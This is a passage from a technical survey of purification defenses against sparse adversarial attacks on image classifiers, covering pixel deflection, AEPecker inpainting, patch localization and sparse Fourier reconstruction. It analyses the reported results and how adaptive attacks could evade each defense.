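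The attacks were all dense, with changes of at most 8 levels out of 255. None of the methods Kim and colleagues tried recovered a useful signal at a JPEG quality of 70 or below. They did not test an attacker who optimizes against the filter, and they acknowledge that an image designed around their chosen detector could plausibly fool both the classifier and the detector.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) builds a more elaborate median into a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a grid of tiles. Its vector median treats a pixel's three color values as one point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to its neighbors. The filter gives more weight to neighbors that are nearby, similar in color or important to the classifier, and it blends the results from windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. The system then classifies many copies of the filtered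 image, each showing only a small part of it, and combines the predictions.

They tested it on ImageNet against LaVAN, an attack that fills small square patches with optimized noise. With one patch covering 1% of the image, robust accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 43.8% for a similar system without the filter. With four patches of that size, it was 46.3% compared with 31.2%. The reported clean accuracy was 79.8%. The patches were always in the corners of the image, and the paper's attack procedure optimizes them against a classifier without the filter.

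On a 224 × 224 image, a patch covering 1% is about 22 pixels square. For more than half of its pixels, even a 7 × 7 window centered on the pixel lies entirely inside the patch. The filter's output there is a weighted average of the patch's own colors, so it can blur the attacker's pattern but can't restore the original image. An attacker who optimized the patch through the filter could choose a pattern that still works after blurring. Khanal and colleagues did not test such an attack.

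## Pixel deflection

Pixel deflection overwrites about a hundred randomly chosen pixels with copies of their neighbors, then smooths the result, whereas a median filter recomputes every pixel. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) designed the method for large photographs. They reasoned that a little natural noise disrupts adversarial changes more than it disrupts classification. The method scored well against JSMA, although the replacement step almost never touches a pixel that the attacker changed.

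### The algorithm

The first step is to find out roughly where the object is, using a class activation map. The last convolutional layer of the classifier has many channels, each of which is a coarse grid $f_k(x,y)$ of responses to some feature. Weighting the channels by how much each one counts toward class $c$ gives a map of the regions that support that class:

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

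Normally one would use the map for the top class, but on an attacked image the top class is probably wrong. Prakash and colleagues found that attacks tend to leave the other leading classes in place. In 38% of cases the wrong label was the classifier's second choice for the original image, and on ImageNet the second choice is often a close relative of the first, such as "African elephant" for "Indian elephant". They therefore average the maps of the top five classes, halving the weight each time:

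$$\widehat M(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{M_{c_i}(x,y)}{2^i}$$

Dividing by the largest value puts this "robust activation map" on a scale from 0 to 1.

The replacement step then runs as follows:

1. Pick a pixel uniformly at random and read its map value $v$.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and continue only if it is greater than $v$.
3. Overwrite the pixel with a randomly chosen pixel from a small square window around it.
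4. Repeat the process $K$ times.

When the algorithm picks a pixel on the object with $v=0.9$, it has a 10% chance of replacing it, compared with 90% for a background pixel with $v=0.1$. The algorithm favors replacing background pixels because attacks scatter changes over the whole image, while classifiers rely mostly on the object. Blanking out the background completely could cause errors, because a classifier may need the sky to recognize an airplane.

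The last step is wavelet denoising. The algorithm separates the image into one brightness channel and two color channels, and a wavelet transform rewrites each channel as coarse averages plus detail coefficients at several scales. Soft thresholding moves every detail coefficient $X$ toward zero by an amount $T$ and deletes those smaller than $T$:

$$Q(X)=\operatorname{sign}(X)\cdot\max(0,\,|X|-T), \qquad T\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_x}$$

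The formula for $T$ comes from BayesShrink, which sets a separate threshold for each band of detail. $\sigma$ is the assumed noise level, and $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the genuine detail in that band. Bands with a lot of texture have a large $\sigma_x$, so they lose little. Inverting the transform gives the cleaned image.

### The ImageNet test

Prakash and colleagues tested the defense on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept only the 76% that the classifier labeled correctly, so its accuracy without an attack or a defense is 100%. The defense used 100 deflections, a window size of 10 and $\sigma=0.04$ against every attack. They call the attacks "white-box" because the attacker can see the classifier's weights, but all of the attacks were non-adaptive.

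The table gives accuracy in percent. IGSM is an iterated version of FGSM. DeepFool and L-BFGS are dense attacks that look for a small L2 change.

| Attack | No defense | Wavelets only | Deflection only | Both, one run | Both, vote of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| JSMA | 25.5 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 4.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
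| L-BFGS | 12.1 | 67.2 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| IGSM | 14.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

On JSMA images, one run of the full defense raised accuracy from 25.5% to 91.5%, and a majority vote over ten runs raised it to 97.0%. Wavelet denoising alone reached 89.1%. The "deflection only" figures probably also come from majority votes, because the same ablation lists the ten-run results for the full defense.

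JSMA was the only sparse attack in the test. Prakash and colleagues describe it as scoring individual pixels, which takes much less computation than the search over pairs that Carlini and Wagner could not run on ImageNet. JSMA failed on a quarter of the images even without a defense.

"Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection" leaves out the one-pixel attack because that attack does not scale well to large images, and pixel deflection needs photographs with plenty of background around the object. The paper tests only the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, saying that the L0 version had seen limited success beyond MNIST and CIFAR and took a lot of computation. However, Xu and colleagues had already run the L0 version on ImageNet, where it fooled the unprotected classifier on every test image.

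### How rarely replacement hits an altered pixel

A 299 × 299 image has 89,401 pixels. Suppose the attacker has altered 100 of them and the defense replaces 100 pixels uniformly at random. Each draw hits an altered pixel with probability 100/89,401, so the expected number of hits is

$$100\times\frac{100}{89{,}401}\approx 0.11$$

The replacement step misses every altered pixel in about nine runs out of ten. Ten runs overwrite about one altered pixel in total, and each vote still comes from an image with nearly all the altered pixels in place.

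The activation map hardly changes this. In the procedure above, it can only cancel replacements, which lowers the number of hits. The expected number of hits would be only 0.22 even if the algorithm kept drawing until it had made 100 replacements, every altered pixel lay in the background with $v=0$, and the map averaged 0.5.

Replacement can also copy an altered pixel's value to a neighboring pixel. Away from the image's borders, a random pixel and its randomly chosen neighbor are equally likely to be altered, so on average replacement doesn't change the number of altered values in the image.

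Wavelet denoising reaches every pixel, but soft thresholding is poor at removing bright specks. Take a 2 × 2 block with three values of 0.2 and one white pixel at 1. The simplest wavelet turns it into an average coefficient of 0.8 and three detail coefficients of size 0.4. With $\sigma=0.04$ and $\sigma_x=0.04$, the threshold is 0.04, so the detail coefficients shrink to 0.36. Inverting the transform gives 0.94 for the white pixel and 0.22 for the others. Removing the detail coefficients completely would take a threshold of 0.4, which BayesShrink would choose only for a band with almost no genuine detail. Even then, all four pixels would end up at 0.4, leaving a gray smudge.

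### Why a small disturbance restores the label

The more likely explanation is that many attacks stop as soon as they succeed. An attack that minimizes the change to the original image ends just past the boundary between the right label and a wrong one, where almost any mild disturbance can undo it.

Random noise can reliably restore the correct label only if the attacked image is near the boundary and the region of wrong labels is narrow. If the boundary were flat, noise would push the image back across it only about half the time. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) gives evidence that the region is narrow. Random changes five times as large as a successful attack typically caused errors on fewer than 5% of images, so the boundary comes close to an ordinary image in only a few directions. An attacker can find one of those directions, but a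 random step away from the attacked image will usually lead back to the much larger region of correct labels.

A simple model shows how this works. Let $m$ be the correct class's lead over its rival, and suppose the attack has pushed it to $-a$. Adding random noise with variance $s^2$ in each pixel value changes the average lead to

$$\mathbb E[m] \approx -a+\tfrac12 s^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ at the attacked image, and its trace measures how sharply the boundary curves around the wrong region. Suppose the curvature term adds 0.5 and the noise makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the attack stopped at $a=0.1$, the average lead is 0.4, and noise restores the right label about 98% of the time. If the attacker continued to $a=2$ and the curvature stayed the same, the average lead would be −1.5 and noise would practically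 never help.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this curvature and found that its largest component was about ten times greater at adversarial images than at the originals. They also tested disturbances including random noise, color rounding and two kinds of compression against attacks tuned for minimal distance. Each could restore accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and the size of the disturbance mattered much more than its type.

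Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, found similar fragility when they slid a small opaque square across CIFAR-10 images. In the example they illustrate, the classifier's prediction for the clean image barely changed, but its confidence on the attacked version dropped sharply. They too attribute the difference to the attacked image's closeness to the decision boundary.

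*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives more direct evidence on sparse attacks. Its method attacks an adversarial image a second time, reducing the classifier's confidence in the current label until the label changes. One version shifts pixels by equal amounts, in steps of 0.001, so a small shift leaves the attacker's extreme pixels in place. This version restored the right label on more than 99% of JSMA images in each of three datasets. The method changes the label of every image it receives, so it needs a separate detector to select the adversarial ones and is not a purifier.

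LocalSearch, another attack that changes a few pixels, tends to leave images further from the boundary because it doesn't use the classifier's gradient. Morimoto and colleagues recovered fewer of these images, between 91% and 99% depending on the dataset and the second attack.

This fragility makes purifiers look better than they are in non-adaptive tests, because an unrelated disturbance of similar size might also have restored the label. Dziedzic and Krishnan call the range of disturbances that restore the label without spoiling the image the "recovery window". An attacker can close it by pushing the image further past the decision boundary, without knowing which purifier is in use. When Dziedzic and Krishnan computed attacks against one type of noise with a single adaptive step, the same images reduced accuracy under five other defenses from above 91% to between 3% and 39%. Sharma and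 Chen's high-confidence attacks on the median filter worked for the same reason.

### Comparing the explanation with the ablations

If pixel deflection worked by overwriting altered pixels, replacing more pixels should help against JSMA. Prakash and colleagues varied the number of replacements in single runs that included wavelet denoising. The second column below shows how many of 100 altered pixels would be overwritten on average, assuming uniform replacement.

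| Deflections | Altered pixels overwritten | Accuracy on JSMA | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 91.7% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 87.7% | 94.7% |
| 10,000 | 10.6 | 67.7% | 80.3% |

Three results are much better explained by a fragile attack than by the removal of altered pixels. Going from 100 to 10,000 deflections overwrites almost a hundred times as many altered pixels but lowers accuracy by 25 points. Deflection without wavelets is clearer evidence, because it changes at most 0.2% of the image and still reached 95.7% accuracy on JSMA. JPEG compression alone, which does not target specks, reached 91.6%.

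The activation map also seems to matter little. Adding it to pixel deflection raised the share of attacked images recovered from 93.1% to 95.2% on the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, but lowered it from 91.4% to 91.1% on DeepFool. Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, left the map out of their experiments on smaller images because it made no significant difference. On MNIST, they also found that pixel deflection and two other random defenses recovered far more images from iterative attacks than from FGSM, whose single step can push an image well past the decision boundary.

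Some of the ablations fit less well. Wavelets alone recovered the right label for only 61.1% of DeepFool images and 31.2% of IGSM images, although both attacks are supposed to stop once they succeed. The attacks in this test may have continued past that point, since Prakash and colleagues tuned them to cause the most errors within a distortion budget. They also report DeepFool at two sizes, 0.02 and 0.08, whereas a strictly minimal attack would have only one. Single-run accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.4% with the larger DeepFool attack, and it also fell with larger versions of the other attacks they retested.

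The type of disturbance matters too. Averaged over all six attacks, replacing pixels with a random neighbor gave 87.5% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the window's mean and 63.8% for its maximum. It is therefore too strong to say that almost any disturbance works. The disturbance must be large enough to move the image back across the boundary but mild enough that the classifier still recognizes the object.

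### The adaptive attack

Prakash and colleagues knew that attackers could defeat a differentiable purifier by following the gradient through it, and they presented their method's lack of a gradient as an advantage. BPDA was designed for defenses that lack a usable gradient. The identity function also approximates pixel replacement unusually well, because 100 deflections leave about 99.9% of pixels unchanged.

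Athalye and Carlini tested the released code on ImageNet. They used BPDA for the replacement step and attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back within the allowed distance after each one. They reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255. In the same note, they also broke a learned denoiser.

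They then tried to make the classifier return a particular wrong label and succeeded on 97% of images. Because the defense is random, they counted an image as a success only if at least nine runs out of ten returned the target label. An image that passes this test also defeats the ten-run vote that produced the 97.0% accuracy on JSMA.

This limit was also strict compared with the original test. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.016, while Prakash and colleagues list distortions of 0.02 to 0.05 for the attacks in their main test. If their normalized figures use the same scale, the adaptive attack did far more damage with a smaller overall change.

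However, this dense attack could slightly alter all 89,401 pixels, so the 0% figure doesn't show how many pixels a sparse attacker would need to change. The number is probably not much higher than for the undefended classifier, since replacement leaves nearly all altered pixels in place and soft thresholding only weakens them, but neither paper tested this.

Kou and colleagues later replaced the majority vote with a small classifier based on how predictions vary across 50 to 100 random runs. On MNIST, this raised accuracy on attacked images by an average of 5.9 points compared with voting. They tested the whole system only against a black-box attack that minimizes L2 distance, and left a white-box attack using EOT for future work because of the computing time.

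A test with a pixel budget would now probably start from sparse-AutoAttack, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes as the current standard. It combines two gradient attacks with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. Against pixel deflection, the gradient attacks would also have to compute gradients through the purifier and average over its random choices.

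## Inpainting pixels with extreme values

Another way to remove specks is to find them and repaint only those pixels. Zuo and colleagues built AEPecker to counter sparse attacks this way. These attacks tend to leave extreme values in small, isolated spots, so AEPecker marks small groups of extreme values and fills them in from their surroundings. This kind of filling, called inpainting, is a standard way to repair scratches in photographs.

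### How AEPecker marks and fills pixels

The purifier first rescales the image so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. It then decides, separately for each color channel, which values to replace. It marks the red value of pixel $i$ if

$$I^R_i<\alpha \quad\text{or}\quad \big(I^R_i>\beta \;\text{ and }\; \min(I^G_i,\,I^B_i)\le\gamma\big)$$

The rules for green and blue have the same form. The thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ define what counts as extremely dark and extremely bright. The third threshold, $\gamma$, exempts sky and other naturally bright areas, which tend to be bright in all three channels. The rule for red therefore does not apply to a bright value if green and blue are both above $\gamma$. Zuo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.7 and tried values from 0 to 0.2 for $\alpha$ and from 0.6 to 0.8 for $\beta$.

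Next, the purifier drops large connected regions from each mask, because a few altered pixels are unlikely to form one. Zuo and colleagues cite a recommended limit of three to ten pixels.

Finally, an inpainting method by Alexandru Telea fills the marked values, working inward from the edge of each hole. Each known pixel $q$ near the missing pixel $p$ predicts its value by extending the local slope of the image, and the method takes a weighted average of these predictions:

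$$I(p)=\frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,\big[I(q)+\nabla I(q)\cdot(p-q)\big]}{\sum_q w(p,q)}$$

Consider again the pixel that an attack moved from [0.32, 0.56, 0.62] to [0.33, 0.55, 0.96]. Take $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.7$, and suppose the image contains both a 0 and a 1, so that rescaling changes nothing. The red value, 0.33, and the green value, 0.55, lie between the thresholds, so the rule leaves them unchanged. The blue value, 0.96, is above 0.7, and red and green are not both above $\gamma$, so the rule marks it. If the neighboring pixels have blue values of about 0.62, the repaired pixel is roughly [0.33, 0.55, 0.62]. The repair removes the large change to blue but not the small changes to red and green.

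### Results on attacks that ignored the purifier

Zuo and colleagues tested the purifier on 1,000 successful CW-L0 images and 1,000 successful JSMA images from CIFAR-10. The classifier had labeled all the original images correctly but got none of the attacked ones right without cleaning. The table gives accuracy after inpainting for each pair of thresholds, with CW-L0 first and JSMA second.

| | $\alpha=0.0$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.2$ |
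|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.6$ | 81.3%, 90.0% | 86.9%, 81.2% | 84.2%, 63.2% |
| $\beta=0.7$ | 80.5%, 94.1% | 87.3%, 88.8% | 86.5%, 74.5% |
| $\beta=0.8$ | 76.0%, 96.1% | 86.2%, 91.2% | 86.5%, 77.3% |

The best results with inpainting were 87.3% for CW-L0 and 96.1% for JSMA, compared with 79.8% and 85.3% for a median filter on the same images. However, the two best results come from different thresholds, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect. The best setting for JSMA is the worst of the nine for CW-L0, where it reaches only 76.0%, less than the median filter. A compromise of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.8$ beats the median filter on both attacks, with 86.2% for CW-L0 and 91.2% for JSMA.

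The preference for $\alpha=0$ on JSMA images makes sense because JSMA, as run here, only brightens pixels. No rescaled value is below 0, so this setting turns off the search for dark pixels, and marking those could only damage the original image. CW-L0 can brighten or darken pixels, and a small positive $\alpha$ catches those it darkens. The two attacks also targeted different classifiers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. The classifier attacked with JSMA had a clean accuracy of 91.96%, compared with 78.86% for the other, and Zuo and colleagues found that the side effects of inpainting affected it less.

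On 1,000 unattacked CIFAR-10 images that the stronger classifier had labeled correctly, inpainting reduced accuracy from 100% to 95.6%. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Inpainting restored 88.2% of the MNIST images attacked with CW-L0 and 86.1% of those attacked with JSMA, while a defense based on a sparse Fourier transform reached 72.8% on CW-L0.

Part of the recovery on CIFAR-10 is probably because the attacks are fragile, as it was with pixel deflection. Zuo and colleagues also tried rounding every channel to eight levels, which leaves a bright speck bright. Rounding alone restored the right label on 56.6% of CW-L0 images and 27.1% of JSMA images. Inpainting raised those figures by about 31 and 69 points, so removing the specks seems to matter, especially against JSMA.

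AEPecker can also use the purifier as part of a detector. A Siamese network, which consists of two small networks with shared weights, processes the image and its inpainted version. If the distance between the two outputs exceeds a threshold, the system treats the image as adversarial and classifies the inpainted version instead. Trained on both attacks, the detector flagged 98.4% of CW-L0 images and 99.5% of JSMA images, with false alarms on 2.0% of clean images. It did about as well when Zuo and colleagues replaced inpainting with color rounding. This suggests that the network learned to recognize the specks themselves, so a high detection rate is not evidence that the inpainting works.

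### Altered pixels that the mask misses

An attacker who knows the thresholds can work out which changes the purifier will leave alone. The table applies the rule to other changes to the example pixel, again with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=\gamma=0.7$.

| New value of [0.32, 0.56, 0.62] | Channels marked | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [0.33, 0.55, 0.96] | blue | bright blue, moderate red and green |
| [0.00, 0.00, 0.00] | all three | every value is below $\alpha$ |
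| [0.11, 0.11, 0.11] | none | every value is just above $\alpha$ |
| [0.32, 0.56, 0.69] | none | blue is just below $\beta$ |
| [0.71, 0.71, 1.00] | none | all three values are above $\gamma$ |
| [1.00, 1.00, 1.00] | none | all three values are above $\gamma$ |

The rule never marks a pure white pixel in a color image, because the condition that protects the sky also protects white pixels. Yet white specks are half of salt-and-pepper noise. Turning the example pixel white changes its three values by 0.68, 0.44 and 0.38, far more than the original attack did, but the purifier leaves it white. With $\alpha=0$, the best setting for JSMA, the rule doesn't mark pure black pixels either.

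White pixels won't suit every attack, because raising blue may push the classifier's output in one direction while raising red and green pushes it in the other. An attacker who has to raise blue alone can raise it only to 0.69, a gain of 0.07 instead of 0.34. If the classifier responds equally to blue at several nearby pixels, five of these smaller changes have the same effect as the original one. With $\beta=0.8$, two are enough. Such an attack therefore needs more pixels when the thresholds are in place, but it is still possible.

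An attacker can also exploit the limit on region size. If the limit is ten pixels, the mask omits a connected group of eleven altered pixels with extreme values in the same channel. CW-L0 typically changes about 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so altering a group of eleven is feasible. A median filter also leaves a solid block almost intact, so the same attack could defeat both purifiers.

A single speck may escape inpainting in the same way if it touches a naturally extreme region. Suppose a lawn has blue values of 0.05 and an attacker raises one of them to 0.96. With $\alpha=0.1$, the rule marks the lawn as too dark and the speck as too bright. The published algorithm puts both in the same mask, where they form one large region, and then removes that region from the mask, so the speck is not inpainted. This may be another reason accuracy on JSMA images fell as $\alpha$ rose.

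The code may not follow the published algorithm exactly. That algorithm would merge white specks with MNIST's nearly all-black background and almost never repaint them. Since the purifier restored most of the MNIST images, the grayscale version presumably handles dark and bright regions separately. If the color version does too, it would repaint specks on a dark lawn but still miss white pixels, pixels with moderate values and large groups of pixels.

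### The adaptive test

Zuo and colleagues tested how hard it is for an informed attacker to avoid extreme values. They ran CW-L0 on 100 CIFAR-10 images and measured what share of the altered pixels had extreme values at each of the last ten optimization steps. The share rose as the number of altered pixels fell, and reached about 90% at the end. They then restarted the optimization along different paths whenever the share exceeded 80%, but kept it below that level in only 5% of cases.

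This shows that CW-L0 rarely avoids extreme values by chance, but an attacker could avoid them deliberately. The Carlini–Wagner attacks already use a change of variables that keeps every value between 0 and 1. An attacker could narrow that range to between 0.1 and 0.7 for the altered pixels, so that none are extreme. The attack would probably need to alter more pixels. Zuo and colleagues did not measure how many more, which matters when the number of altered pixels is limited.

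Their second experiment included the purifier in the attack. They ran CW-L0 on 100 random CIFAR-10 images, inpainted the intermediate image after each step, and checked whether the result still fooled the classifier. If it didn't, they ran the optimization again, up to ten times. The attack altered less than 2% of the pixels and succeeded on 7% of the images. They say these images evaded detection, but they only describe checking the classifier, so it is unclear whether the images also had to evade the Siamese network.

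The attacker in this test knew about the purifier but used it only to accept or reject candidates. The attacker computed gradients on the classifier alone, so each step moved toward an image that would fool the classifier without cleaning. For CW-L0, that usually means concentrating the change in a few extreme pixels, which are the ones AEPecker repaints. The search therefore kept producing candidates that AEPecker could clean, though it occasionally found one that still fooled the classifier after cleaning.

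Zuo and colleagues contrast the 7% success rate of their attack with the 100% success rate of a similar attack by He and colleagues on feature squeezing. The two tests are not equivalent, because the attack by He and colleagues did use the median filter's gradient and left only color rounding out of the optimization. Rounding moves each value slightly, so an attack on the bare classifier is already close to one that works after rounding. Such an attack is a poor starting point against inpainting, which replaces most of what the attacker changed.

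The 7% is therefore a lower limit on the success rate an informed attacker could achieve. Even for this attack it is imprecise, because with 7 successes in 100 images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one type of adaptive attack, which explores different optimization paths. They left attacks that build the defense into the loss function, larger images, and other classifier architectures for future work. They also remark that designers of new sparse attacks will have to balance the number of altered pixels against the size of each change, a trade-off their own test did not explore.

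A limited search found no independent attack on AEPecker, so the 7% figure is the only available result from an adaptive attack on it. The system has not been tested against a strong attack.

### Does inpainting block the gradient?

Zuo and Zeng, two members of the AEPecker team, later made a stronger claim for inpainting in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (2020). Their detector, designed for dense L2 attacks, erases about 10% of an image's pixels at random, fills them with Telea's method and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. They argue that Telea's method hinders attackers who know about the detector, because it solves the Eikonal equation, whose solution is rarely differentiable everywhere.

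That equation gives each missing pixel's distance from the edge of the hole, which depends on the hole's shape and not on the surrounding colors. The weights in Telea's published formula also depend only on positions, so once the mask is fixed, each filled value is a linear function of nearby known values and has an exact gradient. The mask in AEPecker has no useful gradient, because values enter or leave it abruptly when they cross a threshold. An attacker could recompute the mask at each step and treat it as fixed while calculating the gradient.

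Zuo and Zeng also argue that EOT is infeasible against their detector because a CIFAR-10 image has about $7.7\times10^{140}$ possible masks. But EOT needs only a random sample of masks, and the required sample size depends mostly on how much the gradient varies from one mask to another, and little on the total number of masks.

Zuo and Zeng's adaptive test was again a search without the detector's gradient, with up to 150 restarts on each of 500 CIFAR-10 images. It evaded the detector on 21 images (4.2%), and had already reached 3.4% after the first 50 restarts. They interpret the slow growth after that as a sign that the detector is resilient, but it may equally mean that repeating an unsuitable search soon stops helping.

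They also ran the attack only at the lowest confidence setting, $\kappa=0$, because they reasoned that a higher $\kappa$ would add a constraint and make the attack less likely to succeed. But Sharma and Chen had found that raising $\kappa$ was enough to evade the feature squeezing detector.

### Inpainting the regions that matter to the classifier

A defense can repaint the parts of an image that influence the classifier most, instead of looking for suspicious values. *CIIDefence* (Gupta and Rahtu, 2019) takes this approach against changes too small to see. It uses class activation maps to find the three most influential areas for each of the classifier's top five classes. It cuts out a 7 × 7 square at each of these 15 areas, fills the squares with a generative neural network and applies wavelet denoising to the rest of the image.

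The squares cover at most 735 pixels, or about 1.5% of a 224 × 224 image. If a sparse attack changed 100 pixels spread evenly across the image, the squares would contain one or two of them. They would contain more if the attack concentrated on the same influential areas. Only the wavelet denoising would affect the remaining changed pixels, and it weakens them without removing them, as in pixel deflection.

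Ughini (2021), in *Inpainting based strategies against adversarial attacks*, rebuilt the system for a master's thesis and tested it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. All the attacks were dense, and none was adapted to the defense. The system raised a ResNet-101 classifier's accuracy from 30.6% to 58.4% against a weak PGD attack, but only from 1.6% to 16.4% against a stronger one. One reason is that the system relies on the top five classes including the right one, and under the stronger attack they did so for only 30.3% of the images. Ughini's version used a different method for the activation maps and different denoising settings, so the original might have done somewhat better.

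Ughini reports that Gupta and Rahtu tested their defense against BPDA on 500 images, but considers the system weaker than its evaluation implies against an attacker who knows it fully. Nothing in it is random, so an attacker can compute where the squares will be, change pixels elsewhere and use BPDA to get through the denoising. Zuo and Zeng similarly criticize the predictable mask. Their criticism also applies to their own earlier system, AEPecker, because an attacker can predict its mask with a few comparisons per pixel.

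### One-pixel attacks

Altered pixels should be easiest to find and restore when there is only one. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* lists three defenses that try to do this. The first combines a learned denoiser with a step that selects which patches to clean, and stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. The second recovers the image by solving an optimization problem with a hand-tuned weight, and restored 98.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The third compares images to locate the damage before reconstructing it, and reached 92%. The review is inconsistent about whether the first method changes clean images, listing this as a limitation but also crediting the method with keeping them intact.

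The review gives no adaptive results for any of the three purifiers, although an adaptive one-pixel attack would be easy to run. The usual attack uses differential evolution, which tries many candidate pixels, keeps the most damaging ones and recombines them. It needs only the classifier's output, not its gradient, so an attacker can make it adaptive by scoring each candidate after purification instead of before. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could test every position with every combination of fully dark and fully bright channels, which takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 trials per image. The scores of 92% to 98.7% show only that these purifiers can undo a pixel chosen to fool the classifier without purification, so a different pixel might survive.

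### Patches

A patch attack changes every pixel in one compact area, as a sticker on a traffic sign would. AEPecker's mask would miss the patch because it is designed to exclude large connected regions. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) train a neural network to find the patch. One branch of the network looks for the patch's edges, and another looks for the area with abnormally strong internal responses. A second network then fills in the area using the pixels immediately around it.

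They tested the system, called RLID, on 800 photographs of traffic signs, with patches covering 5% of a 256 × 256 image, or about 3,300 pixels. When they made a separate patch for each image without considering the defense, a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 2.4% under one attack and 2.6% under another. With RLID, accuracy under the two attacks was 91.3% and 89.1%, respectively. On clean images, RLID lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the located area was filled. In a separate test with one of these attacks, painting the area black instead of reconstructing it reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 73.9%.

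Chen and Wei then repeated the two attacks with BPDA against RLID and two older patch defenses. Digital Watermarking uses a saliency map to find and remove the patch, and Local Gradients Smoothing suppresses areas with abrupt changes. The table lists accuracy in percent, with AdvP first and LaVAN second. The non-adaptive figures are for patches made separately for each image.

| Defense | Non-adaptive attack | With BPDA |
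|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4, 2.6 | 4.4, 8.8 |
| Digital Watermarking | 79.9, 67.9 | 5.0, 15.0 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 82.4, 85.3 | 77.4, 68.5 |
| RLID | 91.3, 89.1 | 89.4, 88.0 |

Digital Watermarking collapsed under the BPDA attack, so the attack was strong enough to expose at least one weak defense. RLID lost only one or two points. This is better evidence than AEPecker's search, because the attacker used an approximate gradient through the defense, but it may still understate what an attacker could do. Chen and Wei don't specify which differentiable approximation they used for RLID, and the identity function would be a particularly bad choice because RLID paints over the whole patch. RLID consists largely of ordinary neural network layers, so an attacker could probably compute most of its gradient directly and optimize the patch to evade the part of RLID that locates it.

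Chen and Wei identify a simpler way to do that. They report that RLID becomes much less effective when a patch has a shape that was not in its training data, or smoother edges than the patches that were. An attacker can choose both without using more pixels, but the BPDA test used the same two kinds of patch as the ordinary evaluation.

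## Reconstruction from a sparse Fourier transform

AEPecker marks pixels by their color values, so an attacker can escape it by choosing other colors. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, instead proposed a purifier that fits a simple pattern to the whole image and treats the few pixels that fit worst as the attacker's work. They also proved a theorem about how closely it recovers the pattern, whatever values the attacker chooses.

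### An image sparse in waves, an attack sparse in pixels

A cosine transform describes an image of $n$ pixels as a sum of $n$ fixed wave patterns, ranging from uniform brightness to fine checkerboards. Each pattern's coefficient is its strength in the image. Most ordinary images have a few large coefficients and many close to zero, and JPEG compression relies on this. For MNIST, Bafna and colleagues kept only the 40 largest of the 784 coefficients. Training a network on digits rebuilt from those 40 lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

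A sparse attack has the opposite structure. It changes few pixels, but each changed pixel affects nearly all the coefficients a little. Raising one MNIST pixel from 0 to 1 changes no coefficient by more than about 0.07. The attacked image $y$ is therefore the sum of two parts that are sparse in different ways:

$$y = F^{-1}\hat x + e$$

Here $F$ is the cosine transform, $\hat x$ has about $s$ large coefficients, and $e$ is zero except at the $k$ or fewer pixels that the attacker changed. (Bafna and colleagues write $k$ for the number of coefficients and $t$ for the number of pixels.) The defender has to estimate $\hat x$ and $e$ together, because the changed pixels also distort the largest coefficients of $y$, so keeping only those coefficients would not remove $e$.

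Bafna and colleagues do this with iterative hard thresholding, a method from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Both estimates start at zero, and each step updates them:

$$\hat x^{(i+1)} = H_s\big(F(y-e^{(i)})\big), \qquad e^{(i+1)} = H_k\big(y-F^{-1}\hat x^{(i)}\big)$$

$H_s$ keeps the $s$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, and $H_k$ does the same with $k$ entries. The first formula subtracts the suspected changes from the image and keeps the strongest waves in what remains. The second subtracts the waves from the image and keeps the $k$ largest remaining entries as the estimate of the attacker's changes.

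Suppose an image has four pixels, all 0.4, and an attacker raises the last one to 1, so $y=[0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1]$. Let $s=k=1$. The strongest wave at every step is uniform brightness, so the reconstruction is a flat image whose brightness is the average of $y-e$.

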